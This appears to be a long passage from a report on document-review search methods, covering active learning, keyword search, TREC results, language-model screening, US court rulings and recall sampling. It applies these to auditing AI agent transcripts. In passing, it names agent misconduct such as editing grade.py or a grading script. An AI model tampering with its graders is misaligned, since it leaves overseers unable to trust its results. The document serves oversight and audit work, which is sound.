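The table shows how many thousands of documents the reviewer had to read, including training documents, to reach 75% recall. For uncertainty sampling and random training, it uses the training size that turned out best.

| Task | Relevant documents | Continuous active learning | Uncertainty sampling | Random training |
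|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay deals | 2,454 | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| FAS 140 deals | 9,514 | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 1,826 | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football and gambling | 8,850 | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 4,001 | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 6,236 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 1,170 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 15,926 | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Over all eight tasks, continuous active learning took about 75,000 documents, uncertainty sampling 83,000, and random training 365,000. Uncertainty sampling came close to continuous active learning only because the researchers picked the best training size with hindsight, which a real reviewer couldn't do. On task A, uncertainty sampling took 210,000 documents if training stopped after 2,000, and 12,000 if training stopped after 8,000.

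These results may slightly favour continuous active learning. On the four Enron tasks, the simulated reviewer's labels came from Waterloo's 2009 entry, which used the same method. On tasks A to D, documents the original reviewers never saw counted as irrelevant, so a method got no credit for finding relevant ones among them. These problems seem too small to explain a fivefold difference in the amount of reading, especially as the Enron tasks were scored against separate TREC labels.

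The classifier used only the first 30,000 bytes of each document, or roughly 5,000 words, which covers most emails. In a long agent transcript, it would ignore everything the agent did later, so an auditor would have to split the transcript first.

### Keyword starts and random starts

Cormack and Grossman also ran continuous active learning starting with 1,000 random documents instead of 1,000 keyword matches. On seven tasks this made little difference, adding at most 4,000 documents to the review. On the task about financial forecasts, the number of documents that had to be read to reach 75% recall rose from 6,000 to 637,000, or 88% of the collection.

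The random sample for that task contained only two relevant documents. A classifier can't tell from two examples which of their features matter, so its top-ranked documents may contain nothing relevant and give it nothing more to learn from. The expected number of relevant examples among n starting documents is

- n · p for a random sample, where p is the prevalence in the whole collection;
- n · q for a sample of keyword matches, where q is the precision of the keyword query.

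For financial forecasts, p was 0.25% and q was 3.4%. A thousand random documents should therefore contain two or three relevant ones, while a thousand keyword matches should contain about 34. Finding 34 by random sampling would take about 13,600 documents. Luck plays some part in this, because a random start worked as well as a keyword start on the prepay task, where prevalence was only slightly higher.

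Agent misconduct is often much rarer, so a random starting sample will usually contain no examples. But if one in 100 matches for a search pattern contains an episode, 1,000 matches will contain about ten.

Continuous active learning didn't need a very good keyword query to start from. The query for prepay deals was `"pre-pay" OR "swap"`. It found 44% of the relevant documents, and its published recall and precision imply that it matched about 28,000 documents in total. Continuous active learning started from 1,000 of those matches and reached 75% recall after reviewing 6,000 documents. On task C, a 46-term query matched about 12,000 documents and had 26% recall. Continuous active learning started from that query's matches and reached 75% recall after reviewing 4,000 documents.

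A learned search that starts from keyword matches can still find documents that match none of the keywords, because the classifier ranks the whole collection. Its recall is therefore not capped by the keywords, as it is in a two-stage search that uses them as a filter. An auditor with a good pattern for edits to grade.py could use it both to search directly and to start a learned search.

Some lawyers objected that starting from keyword matches would bias the classifier towards similar documents. Cormack and Grossman answer that random samples are also biased, towards common types of document. Their example is a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but only about one relevant spreadsheet, with a 37% chance of none. The classifier might then learn that spreadsheets are irrelevant.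 Searching for a few relevant spreadsheets would prevent this.

Better keywords also helped when training was passive. On the forecasts task, choosing all the training documents from keyword matches reduced the number of documents to read from 99,000 to 16,000, which was still almost three times as many as continuous active learning needed.

None of this shows that active learning beats expert keyword search. The queries for the Enron tasks were quick attempts, and the experiment left out H5's method because it didn't use machine learning.

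### An automatic baseline against skilled searchers

The TREC Total Recall Track of 2015 and 2016 let human experts compete with active learning. Teams submitted documents to a server, which immediately returned the official label for each. The organisers supplied a baseline program that ran continuous active learning without human help. NIST's *Proceedings* (2015) notes that Cormack and Grossman, who helped run the track, had written the program. One participant tried to improve it in 2015 but couldn't beat it consistently, and described it as "extremely strong".

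In 2016 the teams searched 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida for documents on 34 topics, such as bottled water and the 2000 election recount. Two commercial teams combined their own searches and reading with machine learning. One was the e-Discovery Team, made up of four lawyers and another search specialist. The other, catres, came from the company Catalyst. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, report the following average recall, where R is the number of relevant documents for a topic:

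| Measure of recall | Baseline | e-Discovery Team | catres |
|---|---|---|---|
| After submitting R documents | 68% | 67% | 51% |
| After submitting 4R + 1,000 documents | 97% | 87% | 87% |
| When the team chose to stop | 94.5% | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| When it stopped, important documents only | 96.7% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| When it stopped, averaged over 348 subtopics | 94.6% | 73.5% | 70.6% |
| When it stopped, by majority vote of three other assessors | 88.3% | 74.2% | 70.9% |

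The e-Discovery Team found the easier documents about as fast as the baseline, but the baseline then kept finding more. The rows for important documents and subtopics show no sign that automatic search found many routine documents but missed the important or unusual ones, which is a common worry about it.

The experts stopped earlier, so they also submitted fewer irrelevant documents. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Notebook* (Losey, 2016) reports an average precision of 57% for the e-Discovery Team and 25% for the baseline. The baseline's stopping rule made it submit more than 1,000 irrelevant documents on every topic. On a topic about a Bacardi trademark dispute, the baseline found every relevant document but had 3% precision, while the team had 87% recall and 92% precision. A client who pays for each document read might prefer the team's result, though an auditor looking for a few serious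 episodes probably would not.

The team's results varied widely by topic. For the video rental company Movie Gallery, the team had 99.6% recall and 99.4% precision. Its recall was 7% on bottled water, compared with 98% for the baseline, and 94% on George W. Bush, compared with 63% for the baseline. The team had higher recall than the baseline on only two of the 34 topics, but higher precision on 28.

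Losey reports that Boolean keyword searches, which the team tested and refined, worked best on the easy topics. On those topics, machine learning only found a few extra documents or confirmed that nothing was missing. This fits the earlier tests, in which keywords worked well when relevant documents had to contain a particular word. Searching for a company name works much better than searching for a description of conduct.

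The team blamed some of its poor scores on errors in the official labels. Using labels it corrected itself, it calculated 87% recall and 65% precision. Nobody outside the team had checked those corrections, and some of its members worked for Kroll Ontrack, which sold the software they were using. However, the official labels may also have favoured the baseline, because the organisers had used machine learning to help choose which documents to label.

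The votes of the three other assessors provide a partial check. By their judgement, the e-Discovery Team had reached 66% recall after R documents and the baseline 59%, but the baseline was well ahead by the time each stopped. Grossman and colleagues also found similar results for the automatic systems on collections that other people had labelled independently. The baseline's lead at high recall therefore seems real, but it may be smaller than in the official figures.

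The two sides' effort is harder to compare. Under the rules, participants had to submit every document they read, but not all of them did. The e-Discovery Team reports reviewing an average of 121 documents per topic, but it also says that a team member read every email the server marked as relevant, which would be thousands on some topics.

The server also made the task easier for both sides than a real search by giving an authoritative label for each document immediately and for free. An auditor who labels long agent transcripts is slow, sometimes wrong and perhaps unsure what counts as misbehaviour.

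### Keyword searchers with instant feedback

Bill Dimm, whose company Hot Neuron sells the predictive coding software Clustify, has repeatedly challenged conference audiences to write a keyword search that beats his software. eDiscovery Daily's *A Fresh Comparison of TAR and Keyword Search* describes the first round, in which the audience wrote queries for articles about biology or current law. Dimm acknowledged that they had little time, didn't know the collection and couldn't test their queries. The software found more relevant articles than any of the queries, even with half as much reading.

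The 2019 round gave the searchers a much better chance. According to Dimm's account on LexBlog, 42 people submitted 1,924 queries during and just after a 20-minute contest. The system immediately showed them each query's recall, which of the top 100 results were relevant, and which keywords those results contained. Searchers in a real review have to do extra work to get this information.

Dimm scored the first 3,000 and the first 6,000 results of each query. His software was limited to the same total numbers of documents, made up of 200 labelled documents for training and then its top-ranked documents. One version stopped learning after the first 200, and the other kept learning throughout.

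| Topic | Documents read | Average participant's best query | Best query of all | Software, learning stopped | Software, learning continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3,000 | 54.5% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| Biology | 6,000 | 69.5% | 83.2% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Medical industry | 3,000 | 38.5% | 46.8% | 67.3% | 80.7% |
| Medical industry | 6,000 | 51.8% | 64.0% | 83.7% | 88.5% |
| Law | 3,000 | 43.1% | 60.5% | 63.5% | 77.8% |
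| Law | 6,000 | 59.3% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 87.8% |

No query beat either version of the software at equal effort. The contest's short length doesn't seem to explain this, because the best scores rose quickly for ten minutes and then barely moved. Dimm reports that in an earlier round a few law queries beat the version that stopped learning, but only when the searchers could read twice as many documents.

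The results are useful but come from a seller testing his own product on topics he chose. The topics suit a classifier because biology articles contain hundreds of typical words, more than a single query can use. An edit to a grading script, by contrast, may leave one distinctive command. Each score also came from a single query, whereas H5 spent weeks building a large set of narrow queries and sampling their results.

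### Language models that follow written instructions

A language model can judge relevance from a written description, whereas a classifier has to learn it from labelled examples. Senior lawyers already write such a description, called a review protocol, for the people who read the documents. *Beyond the Bar* describes the first study to give such a protocol to GPT-4 in a live legal matter. A 2025 tutorial at ICAIL, a conference on AI and law, included language models in its definition of technology-assisted review.

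Researchers also use language models to screen titles and abstracts for systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question. This resembles an auditor's first pass, because a person reads only what the model keeps. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a test on software engineering reviews, considers such a model useful if it has recall above 95% and precision of around 50%. The models rated papers on a scale, and raising the rating a paper needed to pass increased precision from 12% to 50% but reduced recall.

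*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows* shows how little reading a model may save on a difficult question.

In that study, *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), the best setup used Gemini 3.1 and found 83.9% of 316 eligible records. But it kept 56.7% of all records, and a random selection of that size would have found 56.7% of the eligible ones on average. The 83.9% may also be too high, since the researchers confirmed eligibility only for records that the original review had taken forward. Performance depended on the whole workflow, including how the researchers passed records to the model, not just on the model.

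More expensive models don't always make better judgements. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reports a 2026 test in which the legal software vendor DecoverAI compared nine models. The most expensive model came next to last. The cheapest cost 68 times less and scored only 0.075 below the leader on F1. With just 100 documents, a few different answers could change the ranking, so the test is weak evidence about which model to buy.

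### A language model against active learning

The law firm Redgrave compared a language-model tool with active learning on 45,004 documents from the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant if it bore on whether the company had followed US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Keeling calls the documents deliberately difficult in *Results Are In*, an account published on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools.

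In one workflow, a lawyer wrote prompts and the language model labelled every document. In the other, active learning ranked the documents and 24 reviewers decided which were relevant. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the other labels, and found 73 relevant.

| | Language model | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
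| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The hours come from Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*. The recall figures seem to show that the language model was much better at finding relevant documents. But Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that most of the difference came from the reviewers. They could reject documents that active learning had found, whereas nobody could reject what the language model had flagged. Under the same rule for both tools, recall was:

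| Who makes the final decision | Language model | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| Software | 88% | 97.2% |

Active learning had therefore passed 97% of the relevant documents to the reviewers, who then rejected about a third of them. As in any two-stage search, the two rates multiply, so the whole process kept about 64% of the relevant documents (0.97 × 0.66). Human confirmation can lose episodes, as a poor filter can.

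Active learning reached its 97% only after passing 34,409 documents to the reviewers, about three quarters of the collection, so the figure doesn't make it the better tool. The language model's recall and precision imply that it flagged only about 10,000. Without the reviewers, roughly 9% of the documents from active learning would be relevant, compared with 29% of those from the language model.

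Cormack and Grossman also tested a version of active learning that needs a fixed number of labels. Trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels, it roughly matched the language model at both of the model's usable settings. Training and running it took eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparing the text. They developed this method themselves and ran it after the original results were known, so an independent test would be more convincing.

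The language model probably still needed less human time. If the 1,123 hours covered the 34,409 documents, the reviewers spent about two minutes on each, and at that rate 2,000 labels would take about 65 hours. The full cost is unknown because Relativity declined to give Cormack and Grossman the price details they asked for. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential. The study covers one legal matter and one set of prompts, so it can't show how much a different prompt would change the result.

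The reviewers' quality check had estimated recall at 100%. Cameron explains that the check sampled only documents the process had set aside, so it couldn't detect relevant documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. As in the BART case, the search had missed far more than the people running it had reason to believe.

The expert wasn't a perfect standard either. The researchers later showed him the language model's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant. Among 151 close calls, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Either he had missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or reading the model's reasoning had led him to some wrong answers. The researchers didn't test whether it could also change his mind about documents he had marked relevant, and no second expert checked the changes. An auditor who wants an independent check on a language-model judge should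 therefore have someone label the transcripts before seeing the judge's explanation.

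## Court records: the dispute over keywords and predictive coding

US courts usually call a classifier trained on lawyers' labels "predictive coding". Since 2012, judges have mostly let the side that holds the documents choose between keywords and predictive coding, or use one after the other, if the search was reasonable for its cost. The orders below show what judges accepted and what it cost, but not which method finds more, because none reports a test of both methods on the same documents.

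Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote three of the best-known opinions. He had recommended predictive coding in a trade magazine in 2011, a few months before he first ruled on it.

### What the two sides argued

The producing party hands over documents, and the requesting party has asked for them. A document that fits a request is called responsive.

Lawyers like keywords because both sides can read them. The requesting party can object to a term or propose another, and anyone who runs the agreed terms on the same files gets the same documents. With predictive coding, the result depends on labels that the other side hasn't seen. The requesting party may therefore ask for the seed set, the labelled documents that start the training. This includes irrelevant documents that the producing party would normally keep to itself. Judges have disagreed about whether it must share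 them, as Peck (2015) noted in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*

But a readable list of terms doesn't help much if you don't know what words the documents use. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, compared the way lawyers often choose keywords to the children's game "Go Fish", because the requesting party guesses at words without knowing the other side's terminology. Plaintiffs suing the hip implant maker Biomet turned down an offer to suggest search terms because they didn't know the company's terminology, according to the April 2013 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana in *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation*.

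Peck also doubted that the requesting party needed to see the seed set. The seed set matters much less in continuous active learning, where labelling continues throughout the search. That party can instead ask for an estimate of recall, look for gaps in what it received, or have someone check a sample of the rejected documents.

The main argument for predictive coding was that it found more relevant documents for the same effort. In *Da Silva Moore*, the word "training" matched 165,208 of about three million documents, and the lead plaintiff's name matched 201,179. Many of these were irrelevant, and reading them all would have been expensive. Judge Peck also cited Blair and Maron's finding that keyword searches had 20% recall, and wrote that the TREC Legal Track had replicated this result.

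That evidence was weaker than it seemed, partly because the TREC queries returned short lists. Peck also relied on Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article and, by 2015, on their simulations of active learning. Neither compared predictive coding with expert keyword search.

Litigants cited figures with even less support. The Biomet plaintiffs claimed that predictive coding found 75% to 95% of relevant documents. Judge Robert Miller traced the 75% to a *New York Law Journal* article about a Virginia case, in which the defendants had only proposed 75% as a sufficient target. He could find no source for the 95%.

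The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs objected that the predictive coding protocol didn't define success, because it set no limit on how many relevant documents could turn up in a final sample of rejected documents. Peck thought it was too early to set one. He wrote that a single very important document might require more training, while several that added nothing new might not matter. He later argued that courts shouldn't hold predictive coding to a higher standard than keywords, since this would discourage people from using it. The plaintiffs' complaint was reasonable, but it applies to keyword searches too. The lawyers in the BART case accepted their results without sampling the documents their searches hadn't retrieved.

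Another dispute is over whether to use keywords to shrink a collection before predictive coding. Grossman and Cormack point out that this assumes the excluded documents are not responsive. Serhan (2016) argued against the practice in *Calling an End to Culling*. The law firm Winston & Strawn replied in *Proportionality, Not Perfection, Is What Matters* that a ban would make little sense, because if lawyers can't reasonably filter with keywords before predictive coding, it is unclear when they could. One answer is that they can when a sample of the excluded documents shows that the filter removed few responsive ones. Keywords may pass that test in some cases. Losey (2015), in *To Cull a Mockingbird*, is critical of keyword filters but thinks they can work well in simple cases that depend on an unusual name.

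The party producing the documents wanted predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore* and keywords in a later case against New York City, and Biomet used both. Cost was part of the argument each time, so a party's preference is poor evidence of which search is more complete.

### Peck's three opinions

*Da Silva Moore* was a sex discrimination suit against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL. Both sides accepted predictive coding in principle but disagreed about how to use it. MSL wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at $5 each, or $200,000 in total. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" and wouldn't approve a cutoff before anyone knew how many important documents would fall below it.

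The protocol he approved used keywords to help train the software. MSL's senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails, the top 50 results from various Boolean searches, and another 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. The software would then go through seven rounds of training, with the lawyers checking at least 500 documents in each. Finally, they would check 2,399 documents the software had rejected. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it labelled. Because the keywords only supplied training examples, they did not set an upper limit on recall.

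Peck gave five reasons for approving predictive coding: the parties' agreement, the volume of documents, the method's superiority to the alternatives, the need to control costs, and MSL's openness. He wrote that no lawyer could honestly certify that a production from three million emails was complete, whatever the method, and that the rules don't require lawyers to do so.

In 2015 Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use predictive coding. Courts had refused to force a producing party to use it in *Biomet* and *Kleen Products*, but in both cases that party had already spent over $1 million on its search. A Delaware judge once told both sides in a case involving the Hooters restaurants to use predictive coding, though neither had asked for it. The plaintiff later avoided the requirement because it had too few documents for predictive coding to save money.

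An agreement between the parties could outweigh accuracy. In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), an insurer had agreed to have people read all the keyword matches, then asked to use predictive coding on them instead. The judge thought predictive coding was "far more accurate" than keywords or human review but held the insurer to its agreement. Another judge allowed almost the same switch that year in *Bridgestone v. IBM*.

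In *Hyles v. City of New York* (Peck, 2016), the court had to decide whether it could impose predictive coding before the search began. Pauline Hyles, a city employee, had sued for discrimination after a demotion and wanted the city to use predictive coding. The city preferred keywords. It cited the cost and doubted that the two sides could agree on a seed set, because their earlier negotiations had gone badly. The city's own salaried staff would read the documents, so it had less to gain from cutting reading time.

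Peck agreed with Hyles that predictive coding was generally cheaper and better, and wrote that he would have liked the city to use it, but he refused to order it. Under a principle published by the Sedona Conference, the producing party is best placed to choose its own method, and its search must be reasonable and proportional but need not be the best available. The city might have to search again if Hyles later showed that its production was deficient, but she would have to show this without seeing the documents the city's keywords had missed.

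### How much Biomet's keyword filter discarded

Biomet faced hundreds of plaintiffs over its metal-on-metal hip implants. It collected 19.5 million documents and used keywords to cut them to 3.9 million, then removed duplicates, which left 2.5 million. Lawyers trained predictive coding software on a sample of these, then used it to select documents for review. The plaintiffs said the keyword step had "tainted" the process. They asked the court to make Biomet apply predictive coding to all 19.5 million documents, with both sides training the software.

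Biomet had drawn random samples to estimate how many documents were responsive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana gives two ranges in its order, each at 99% confidence. The document counts and midpoints below are calculated from those ranges.

| | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive share of all 19.5 million documents | 1.37% | 1.92% | 2.47% |
| Responsive documents in the collection | 267,150 | 374,400 | 481,650 |
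| Responsive share of the 15.6 million without a keyword | 0.55% | 0.94% | 1.33% |
| Responsive documents discarded | 85,800 | 146,640 | 207,480 |

The keyword step therefore discarded between about 86,000 and 207,000 responsive documents. Predictive coding could not recover them, as in any two-stage search, so the highest possible recall was

ceiling = 1 − (responsive documents discarded) / (responsive documents in the collection).

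- The lowest ceiling combines the most discarded with the fewest in the collection: 1 − 207,480 / 267,150 = 22%.
- The highest combines the fewest discarded with the most in the collection: 1 − 85,800 / 481,650 = 82%.
- The midpoints give 1 − 146,640 / 374,400 = 61%.

*Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013), a blog post by the predictive coding vendor Backstop LLP, reached the same range. Losey reports that William Webber, who studied how to evaluate legal searches, put the maximum at about 60%.

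The range from 22% to 82% overstates the uncertainty, because the ceiling would reach either end only if both estimates were wrong in opposite directions. If the two samples were independent, a 99% interval for the ceiling would be roughly 35% to 80%. All these figures include duplicates, so the share of distinct documents lost could be different.

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) noted that the keywords may have excluded more responsive documents than they kept. This is possible within these ranges but not the most likely result. The firm also read the order's 16% figure as the share of keyword matches that were responsive. That can't be right if the sampling was sound, because 16% of the 3.9 million matches is 624,000, more than the highest estimate of responsive documents in the whole collection. The order describes the 16% as the share of the original documents left after keyword search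 and deduplication, but that doesn't match its other totals either.

### Why the judge accepted it

Judge Miller had to decide whether Biomet had met its obligations and, if so, whether it should do more. He wrote that he didn't have to decide whether predictive coding was better than starting with keywords. The federal rules require judges to limit discovery when the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit, a standard lawyers call proportionality. Judges must consider the needs of the case, the amount of money in dispute, the parties' resources, and the importance of the issues and the evidence.

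Biomet had spent about $1.07 million and expected to spend between $2 million and $3.25 million in total. *Predictive Coding, Proportionality, and Productions* (Taylor, 2013) reports Biomet's estimate that starting again would cost another $3 million to $8 million. The judge put the cost in the low seven figures and concluded from Biomet's samples that the new search would find "a comparatively modest number of documents". He ruled that the plaintiffs could have the new search only if they paid for it.

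Some of the plaintiffs' lawyers had warned Biomet to wait for the cases to be combined before starting its search, and the plaintiffs argued that it had gambled by going ahead. The judge disagreed, because Biomet had obligations in the separate cases and other courts were pressing it to meet them.

The judge's description of the missing documents is hard to defend. At the midpoints of the estimates, the keyword search had discarded 39% of the responsive documents. The plaintiffs needed that figure, and the judge had the numbers to calculate it. Biomet's expert had called 0.94% very low, which it is, but it measures the share of the 15.6 million discarded documents that were responsive. The plaintiffs had cited studies of poor keyword recall, including one from 1985, but the judge found nothing in the record that equated modern keyword searches with the Boolean searches in those studies.

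The judge's decision is easier to defend than his reason for it. Suppose predictive coding finds 75% of the responsive documents in whatever it searches, the figure the plaintiffs used. At the midpoints of the estimates, Biomet's process would find about 171,000 responsive documents for $2 million to $3.25 million, or $12 to $19 each. Searching the rest would find about 110,000 more for $3 million to $8 million, or $27 to $73 each. A judge could reasonably think that too expensive, especially if the new documents mostly repeated what the plaintiffs already had. But the search would have increased the number found by 64%, and the judge didn't discuss in his order whether any of the missed documents in the sample were important.

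Biomet had offered to hand over the remaining non-privileged documents from the 2.5 million so that the plaintiffs could check its work. These could reveal only the predictive coding software's mistakes, not the keyword filter's. But the judge assumed that Biomet would also share the non-privileged documents from its statistical sample, which would give the plaintiffs some idea of what the filter had discarded. Four months later he declined to make Biomet identify its seed set, though he criticised the company's "unexplained lack of cooperation", according to K&L Gates' *Court Declines to Compel Identification of Seed Set, Encourages Cooperation* (2013).

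Proportionality is a riskier standard for an auditor of agent transcripts. If a developer's filter discards 39% of 374,000 responsive documents, the auditor can probably still learn most of what happened from the rest, but if it discards two of five serious incidents, the auditor may learn nothing about those two from the other three.

### Language-model review in court

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising professional social networking and overcharging them. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings over the files of 19 employees and give the matches to Relativity aiR, a tool that uses a language model. The model would make the final decision about which of 204,444 documents were responsive. It needed no seed set, and people would check samples from each category it assigned.

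ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three of the plaintiffs' demands in an order signed on June 30, 2026. The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to stop filtering with search strings, run the model on all the employees' files, and disclose figures on how well the review worked. In DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), Peck, now retired from the bench, and a colleague describe the order as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. The plaintiffs hadn't challenged that use of the model, so Beeler didn't have to compare the model's accuracy with anything else.

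Beeler approved the keyword filter partly on the authority of *Biomet*, an order that had accepted a filter with a likely ceiling of about 60%. Nobody outside LinkedIn can calculate the ceiling of the filter she approved. According to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), the plaintiffs had objected to filtering in general without challenging particular strings. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days.

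A language model could read the files more cheaply, but this didn't change the result, because LinkedIn would still have had to pay to process and host everything first. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. This argument for filtering first is weaker for agent transcripts, because developers usually already store them as text, so the price of having the model read them matters more.

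The plaintiffs also asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. Beeler refused because courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for evidence about how the other side searched (Holland & Knight, 2026). The plaintiffs would first have to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. ComplexDiscovery notes that this is difficult because only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. The estimates probably wouldn't have shown what the keyword filter missed anyway, because they concerned the model's predictions and the model never saw the documents the filter excluded.

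Litigants can also agree on rules for language-model review in advance. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the two sides negotiated a protocol that treats generative AI as its own category of document review, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). An outside auditor usually can't seek a court order, so it should agree on terms with the developer before the search begins. Those terms should let the auditor sample the transcripts rejected by the first filter as well as those rejected by the model.

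## Estimating recall by sampling and deciding when to stop

An auditor who has access to the rejected transcripts still has to estimate recall from a sample of them. Suppose a search with the same error rates as the one in the first section runs on a collection 100 times larger, with a million documents, 10,000 of them relevant. The search flags 20,000 documents, 8,000 of them relevant. Its recall is therefore 80%, but the auditor doesn't know that. Reviewers have read everything the search flagged and can read another 3,000 documents to check it. Most ways of choosing those 3,000 can only show that recall is between about 65% and 90%. If the documents were agent transcripts that took 15 minutes each to read, the check would take 750 hours.

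### Four ways to choose the sample

The simplest method draws the 3,000 documents at random from the whole collection. On average the sample will contain 30 relevant documents, 24 of which the search found:

recall ≈ (relevant documents in the sample that the search found) / (relevant documents in the sample) = 24/30 = 80%.

Although the reviewers read 3,000 documents, the estimate depends on only 30 of them.

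An elusion sample comes only from the 980,000 documents the search rejected. If N₀ is the number of rejected documents, n₀ the number sampled, r₀ the number of relevant ones in the sample and R₁ the number of relevant documents the search found, then

missed documents ≈ N₀ · r₀ / n₀, and recall ≈ R₁ / (R₁ + missed documents).

A typical sample will contain six relevant documents. That gives 980,000 · 6 / 3,000 = 1,960 missed documents and a recall of 8,000 / 9,960, or 80%.

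A control set is a random sample that someone labels before the search begins and keeps out of the training data. The auditor can check at any time what share of the sample's relevant documents the search has found. This share gives the same estimate of recall as the first method, with the same uncertainty.

Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. Each relevant document in the sample counts as 1/π documents, where π is its chance of entering the sample. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

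recall ≈ (sum of 1/π over relevant sampled documents that the search found) / (sum of 1/π over all relevant sampled documents).

Suppose the 80,000 rejected documents that the classifier ranked highest contain 1,900 of the 2,000 missed documents. The auditor samples 1,600 of those 80,000 and 1,400 of the other 900,000 rejected documents. Each relevant document in the sample counts as 50 if it comes from the first group and about 643 if it comes from the second. The sample will typically contain 38 relevant documents from the first group and none from the second, so the auditor would estimate 1,900 missed documents. The 8,000 relevant documents that reviewers have already read count as one each.

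The intervals in this table are approximate and follow a method that Webber (2012) recommends in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*.

| Sample of 3,000 | Typical result | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whole collection | 30 relevant, 24 of them found | 80% | 63% to 91% |
| Control set | 30 relevant, 24 of them found | 80% | 63% to 91% |
| Elusion sample | 6 missed documents | 80% | 66% to 91% |
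| Stratified rejects | 38 missed documents in the upper group, 0 in the lower | 81% | 69% to 84% |

The stratified sample does best because the classifier ranks most of the missed documents in the upper group. If half of them were in the lower group, most of this advantage would disappear. Even with a good ranking, about one sample in seven will include one relevant document from the lower group, which lowers the recall estimate from 81% to 76%.

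TREC's 2010 task for trained systems sampled even more unevenly. Cormack and colleagues had assessors read every document that any run ranked in its top 100, but they sampled only 0.09% of the lowest stratum, which averaged about 604,000 documents. Each relevant document found there therefore counted as roughly 1,090 in the estimate. For one request, the estimated number of relevant documents was 2,544, with a 95% interval from 479 to 4,608.

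Estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a random sample containing roughly 385 relevant documents, according to Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*. If one document in 100 is relevant, that means reading about 38,500 documents.

The countdown method is a shortcut that gives worse results. It estimates the total number of relevant documents from a random sample, then divides the number found by that total. In the example, the 30 relevant documents in the sample imply 10,000 in the collection, but the 95% interval runs from about 6,900 to 14,100, which would put recall anywhere from 57% to an impossible 116%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) point out in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that overestimating the total can also keep a review from stopping, because it may read the whole collection without finding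 that many relevant documents.

### Low elusion with poor recall

Elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant, sounds reassuring because it is nearly always small. These four searches each flag 20,000 of the million documents:

| Relevant documents found | Elusion | Recall | Chance that 500 random rejects contain nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.20% | 80% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 0.51% | 50% | 8% |
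| 2,000 | 0.82% | 20% | 2% |
| 0 | 1.02% | 0% | 0.6% |

A good search and a useless one differ by less than one percentage point of elusion. Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. The protocol in *Da Silva Moore* used that sample size. A two-point margin would cover every search in the table.

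The two-point margin applies to the worst case, in which half of the rejected documents are relevant. When elusion is near 0.2%, a sample of 2,399 gives a narrower interval, from about 0.08% to 0.46%. That interval still corresponds to recall anywhere from 64% to 91%. An auditor should convert both ends of an elusion interval into recall before deciding whether a search was good enough.

### Why simple intervals mislead

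Webber gives an example with 2,000 retrieved documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and 100,000 unretrieved documents, 3,000 of them relevant. True recall is 25%. An evaluator samples 100 documents from each group, so each relevant document in the second sample stands for 1,000. If the first sample is exactly right, the estimate depends on the second sample like this:

| Relevant documents among 100 unretrieved | Estimated recall |
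|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 14% |

An unusually low count of missed documents raises the recall estimate much more than an unusually high count lowers it. Over many samples the estimate averages 31%, six points too high. In about one sample in 20, the evaluator will find no missed documents and estimate perfect recall.

The usual interval makes this worse. It treats recall as normally distributed, with a variance of

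Var(recall) ≈ (Var(R̂₁) · R̂₀² + Var(R̂₀) · R̂₁²) / (R̂₁ + R̂₀)⁴,

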